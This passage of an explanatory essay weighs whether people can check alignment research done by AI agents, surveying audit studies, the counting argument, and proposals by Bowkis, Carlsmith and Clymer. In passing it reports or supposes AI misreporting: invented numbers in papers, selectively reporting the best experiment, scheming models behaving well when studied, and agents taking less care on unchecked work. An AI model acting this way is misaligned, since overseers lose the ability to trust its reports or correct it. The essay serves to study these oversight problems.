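But someone still has to choose the tests. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck, and Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalize. New or very rare failures may have no benchmark. A high score on a deception test is easy to confirm, but judging whether the test captures the deception that matters requires interpretation.

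### Comparing a report with the work behind it

Readers can interpret an experiment only if the report describes it correctly. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which four of seven papers by an automated research system contained wrong or invented numbers.

Auditors catch many more such problems when they can see how the work was done. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) had language models look for four kinds of flaw in automated research. The models were right 53.7% of the time, little better than chance, when given only the finished paper, and 81.5% of the time when also given the logs and code. An auditor can see from the logs, for instance, that an agent ran many experiments and reported only the best one.

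Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested in *DiscoveryAgent* whether an AI auditor helps people find errors in research. They planted errors in an AI-written paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had only the paper and its code, and together they found one planted error. The other four could also question an AI auditor with access to the full research record, and found an average of 3.5 errors each. The groups were tiny, and the second group also had access to more information. But such a record can include tens of thousands of lines of code, so reviewers could have made only limited use of it in an hour without the auditor.

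This is good evidence against the strong form of the redundancy objection. Given the same hour, aided reviewers found errors that unaided ones missed, and they could confirm a reported mismatch by checking the relevant entry in the record. When an auditor reports no errors, that is weaker evidence that there are none. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best AI system found 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. On a different set of papers, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that the best systems caught 57–73% of subtle planted errors, while the weakest caught under 5% even of blatant ones.

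Automatic checks have a different weakness, since they can miss a false result that also appears in the data and logs. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a program that traces each number in a report to its source. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their own data or logs, but none of the 25 whose data and logs contained the same false result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. It was less reliable on scientific code, where it flagged 73% of defective programs but also 36% of correct ones. If a tenth of the programs were defective, fewer than one in five of those it flagged would be defective.

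Human review is not a high standard to beat. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that human peer reviewers catch fewer errors than people commonly assume. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who compared human and AI reviews of published papers said some AI reviewers found problems in the code that the human reviewers had missed. But all these checks mostly concern whether the work was done properly and reported accurately, and researchers can still draw the wrong conclusion about a model's honesty from a sound experiment that they report faithfully.

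### The ignorant client

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) illustrates the difficulty with a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it can be done in principle.

Wentworth expects people who outsource alignment research to be in the client's position. They may ask for something incoherent, or they may misunderstand the answer. They may also choose the wrong expert, because recognizing expertise takes some expertise. With AI, this means they could reward a model for sounding like an alignment expert instead of reasoning like one. Worst of all, they may not notice that anything has gone wrong, and so have no reason to try again.

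In one of his examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. A researcher examines the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The researcher's boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them, so they can trust its answer. The finding is correct, but the boss overlooks that an answer can be unreliable without being deceptive.

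Wentworth recommends that people learn more about alignment themselves, and he thinks even partial knowledge would help. His argument therefore does not imply that outsourcing always fails. A later reviewer of his essay agreed that ignorant clients are at risk, but replied that people can understand ideas they could not have invented, since otherwise someone who solved alignment could never convince anyone else. The reviewer thought outsourcing might work if people went step by step and examined each proposal at length, but worried that a reckless company would not do this.

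Estimates of the effort needed to check research should include the effort of learning how to check it. In another discussion, a participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth as much effort as learning what makes encryption secure. People who already have that knowledge can assess a new design with relatively little effort, but alignment researchers are still acquiring the equivalent knowledge in their field.

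### Counting proposals that look good

In the 2022 discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth objected that choosing proposals because they look promising also favors those that fool the reviewer. Another participant illustrated this by supposing that, of all possible 10,000-bit texts, 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being correct.

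More careful review helps little in this calculation. The same participant guessed that 2²⁵⁰ proposals would convince Paul Christiano after a day's thought, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. By these guesses, only about one in a quadrillion convincing proposals would be correct even after five years.

Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to proposals written by people, so it would imply that almost all human work that looks like good alignment research is persuasive but bad. He thought this was only partly true. He also objected that the argument reaches nearly the same conclusion whether the evaluator is poor or excellent. He thought that how well people can evaluate arguments about alignment determines whether delegation works, so an argument that makes that ability almost irrelevant until it is nearly perfect must be missing something.

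Software offers a way to test the counting argument. For any test suite, programs that store the expected outputs and do something useless on every other input vastly outnumber programs that work, so by this argument almost every program that passes should be useless. But the maintainers in METR's study would have accepted roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models had learned from human code, which made them far more likely to produce sensible programs than if they had picked at random from all passing programs.

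So the number of bad proposals matters less than how likely the generator is to write them. The participant who supplied the numbers added that, to produce correct proposals, an AI system also needs a preference for truth strong enough to narrow the field by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and that more selection for looking good cannot supply it. Honest human researchers have this preference. An AI system might acquire it from human writing, but training for approval could weaken it. The counting argument shows that approval alone is not enough, but it does not show that evaluation is hopeless.

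### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed case for pessimism in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They work at UK AISI, and Irving, who helped invent debate, is a coauthor. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even assuming that the AI agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

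They are mainly concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge with systematic errors. Recognizing a bus in a picture is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people do it well even if they can't define a bus. Judging what an honesty test implies about a future model is much harder.

People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI mistakes may be harder to catch:

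- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
- AI agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Some future arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow.

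In most sciences, later work exposes many errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and the theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct their errors in time, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

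These reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human errors. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers catch fewer errors from stronger generators, which supports part of the argument, though they used problems with known answers. The audit experiments support the opposite view for one kind of error, because AI agents can leave a complete record of their work and human researchers rarely do.

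### Smaller questions that still need judgment

Decomposition is meant to make fuzzy tasks easier to supervise, but some of the pieces will be fuzzy as well. To assess a model's safety, someone may have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to an ordinary one. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment.

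Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting a task still helps as long as people can judge each piece more accurately than the whole. They consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

Judging the pieces of an argument more accurately than the whole may not be enough for methods that use every piece, because errors in the pieces add up. Suppose people judge a whole argument correctly 60% of the time and each of its ten pieces correctly 90% of the time. If the conclusion requires all ten judgments to be right and the errors are independent, people will reach the right conclusion only about 35% of the time. Debate avoids this problem because the judge rules on only one piece.

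### Ten papers with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Ten papers then each report that the model passed a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, passing all ten reduces the chance of scheming to about 0.1%.

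Now suppose all ten tests depend on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%, more than 90 times the earlier figure. Further papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents that have the same parameters and training data. Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique. Others may be unknown, or may appear only when a new model has an ability that several papers assumed models lacked.

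Existing oversight schemes offer little help with this. Debate usually breaks a claim into steps that support it by agreed rules, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. Safety engineers sometimes map these dependencies with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of one claim depends on others. But people can include only the dependencies they know about. They could also ask an agent to select a few key papers, which would simplify the dependencies but require trust in the agent's selection.

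For overall assessments, the objection holds against current schemes. These schemes can improve the evidence that goes into an assessment, but people still have to make the hardest judgment, which is how much all the evidence proves together, and they may be bad at it.

### Judging the researcher instead of the research

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. A physics student can trust a textbook on string theory partly because its authors are competent and were trying to get it right. People also rely on evidence of competence and good intent when they read a colleague's paper, but they have less of it for AI systems.

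People could gather more evidence about whether to trust a model by studying how it behaves across many situations or by examining its internal workings. If the model proves reliable wherever they can check its output, and they understand why, they may be justified in trusting it where they can't check. This could save a lot of labor, because one investigation would support trust in thousands of the model's papers.

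Carlsmith proposes starting with experimental work, which people can judge relatively well. AI agents could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, generalization and the internal workings of models. The results would help people decide how far to trust AI systems with conceptual research. He thinks an AI system that matches the best human researchers might be enough at first, and its work should be easier to judge than a superhuman system's.

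The plan depends on whether people can do enough of the conceptual work themselves in the meantime. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can but doesn't assume it. Process-focused evaluation also fails if the model is scheming, because the model could behave well whenever it thinks people are studying it. People would then have to rely on checking its output, which works better for experiments than for conceptual arguments.

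### An answer to "garbage in, garbage out"

Critics such as Yudkowsky and Wentworth doubt that people who are confused about alignment can train an AI system to be less confused than they are. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) summarizes their concern as "garbage-in, garbage-out".

He answers that people can grade how an agent changes its mind in response to evidence, and whether it identifies important uncertainties, without knowing the right conclusions. To keep their own opinions out of the grades, they can choose questions on which they have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrollment. An agent that improves its beliefs as well as the best human researchers do could start with poor views on alignment and end up with better ones than its trainers have.

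Clymer also suggests that developers could train agents only on data from before 2020, then test whether they can forecast later events and discover important results published since. People could grade the agents' answers without judging new research themselves.

Clymer's proposal requires agents that are not "egregiously misaligned", meaning that they mostly do their work in earnest, as human employees do. An agent that only wanted approval would also appear to seek the truth as long as this earned good grades. Clymer accepts this and wants alignment researchers to concentrate on detecting and preventing such misalignment. The hard part of his method is therefore judging the agent's motives rather than its research. That is progress if the motives are easier to judge, which nobody has shown.

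Commenters raised two further problems. An agent might be able to tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate, and take less care with the original research. Graders may also miss subtle errors in work that looks good, even when they attend to the reasoning, and these are the errors that worry critics most. Clymer replied that training would teach agents to look for such errors themselves, to the extent that people could identify them.

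Bowkis and colleagues see a related difficulty in any training on easier tasks. A developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent may learn only their flaws. To find out, someone has to evaluate the new tests, which people couldn't do in the first place. The chess experiments on weak-to-strong generalization showed that success on moderately hard problems can disappear on harder ones.

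### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

No one has settled whether the objection holds for interpretations and conceptual arguments. Further experiments can often correct an interpretation, and AI agents could make those experiments much easier to run. There is little evidence either way for conceptual arguments. The audit studies used planted errors that were known in advance, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about whether an argument contains an error.

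Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One is sandwiching, in which non-experts judge research questions that experts can answer. The other is to give agents the records of finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, and compare the agents' conclusions with what the human researchers eventually found. To test assessments of many papers at once, one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of research, and another team could look for them with AI help.

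Such experiments would still provide only indirect evidence about a safety assessment for a model more capable than any that people have tested.
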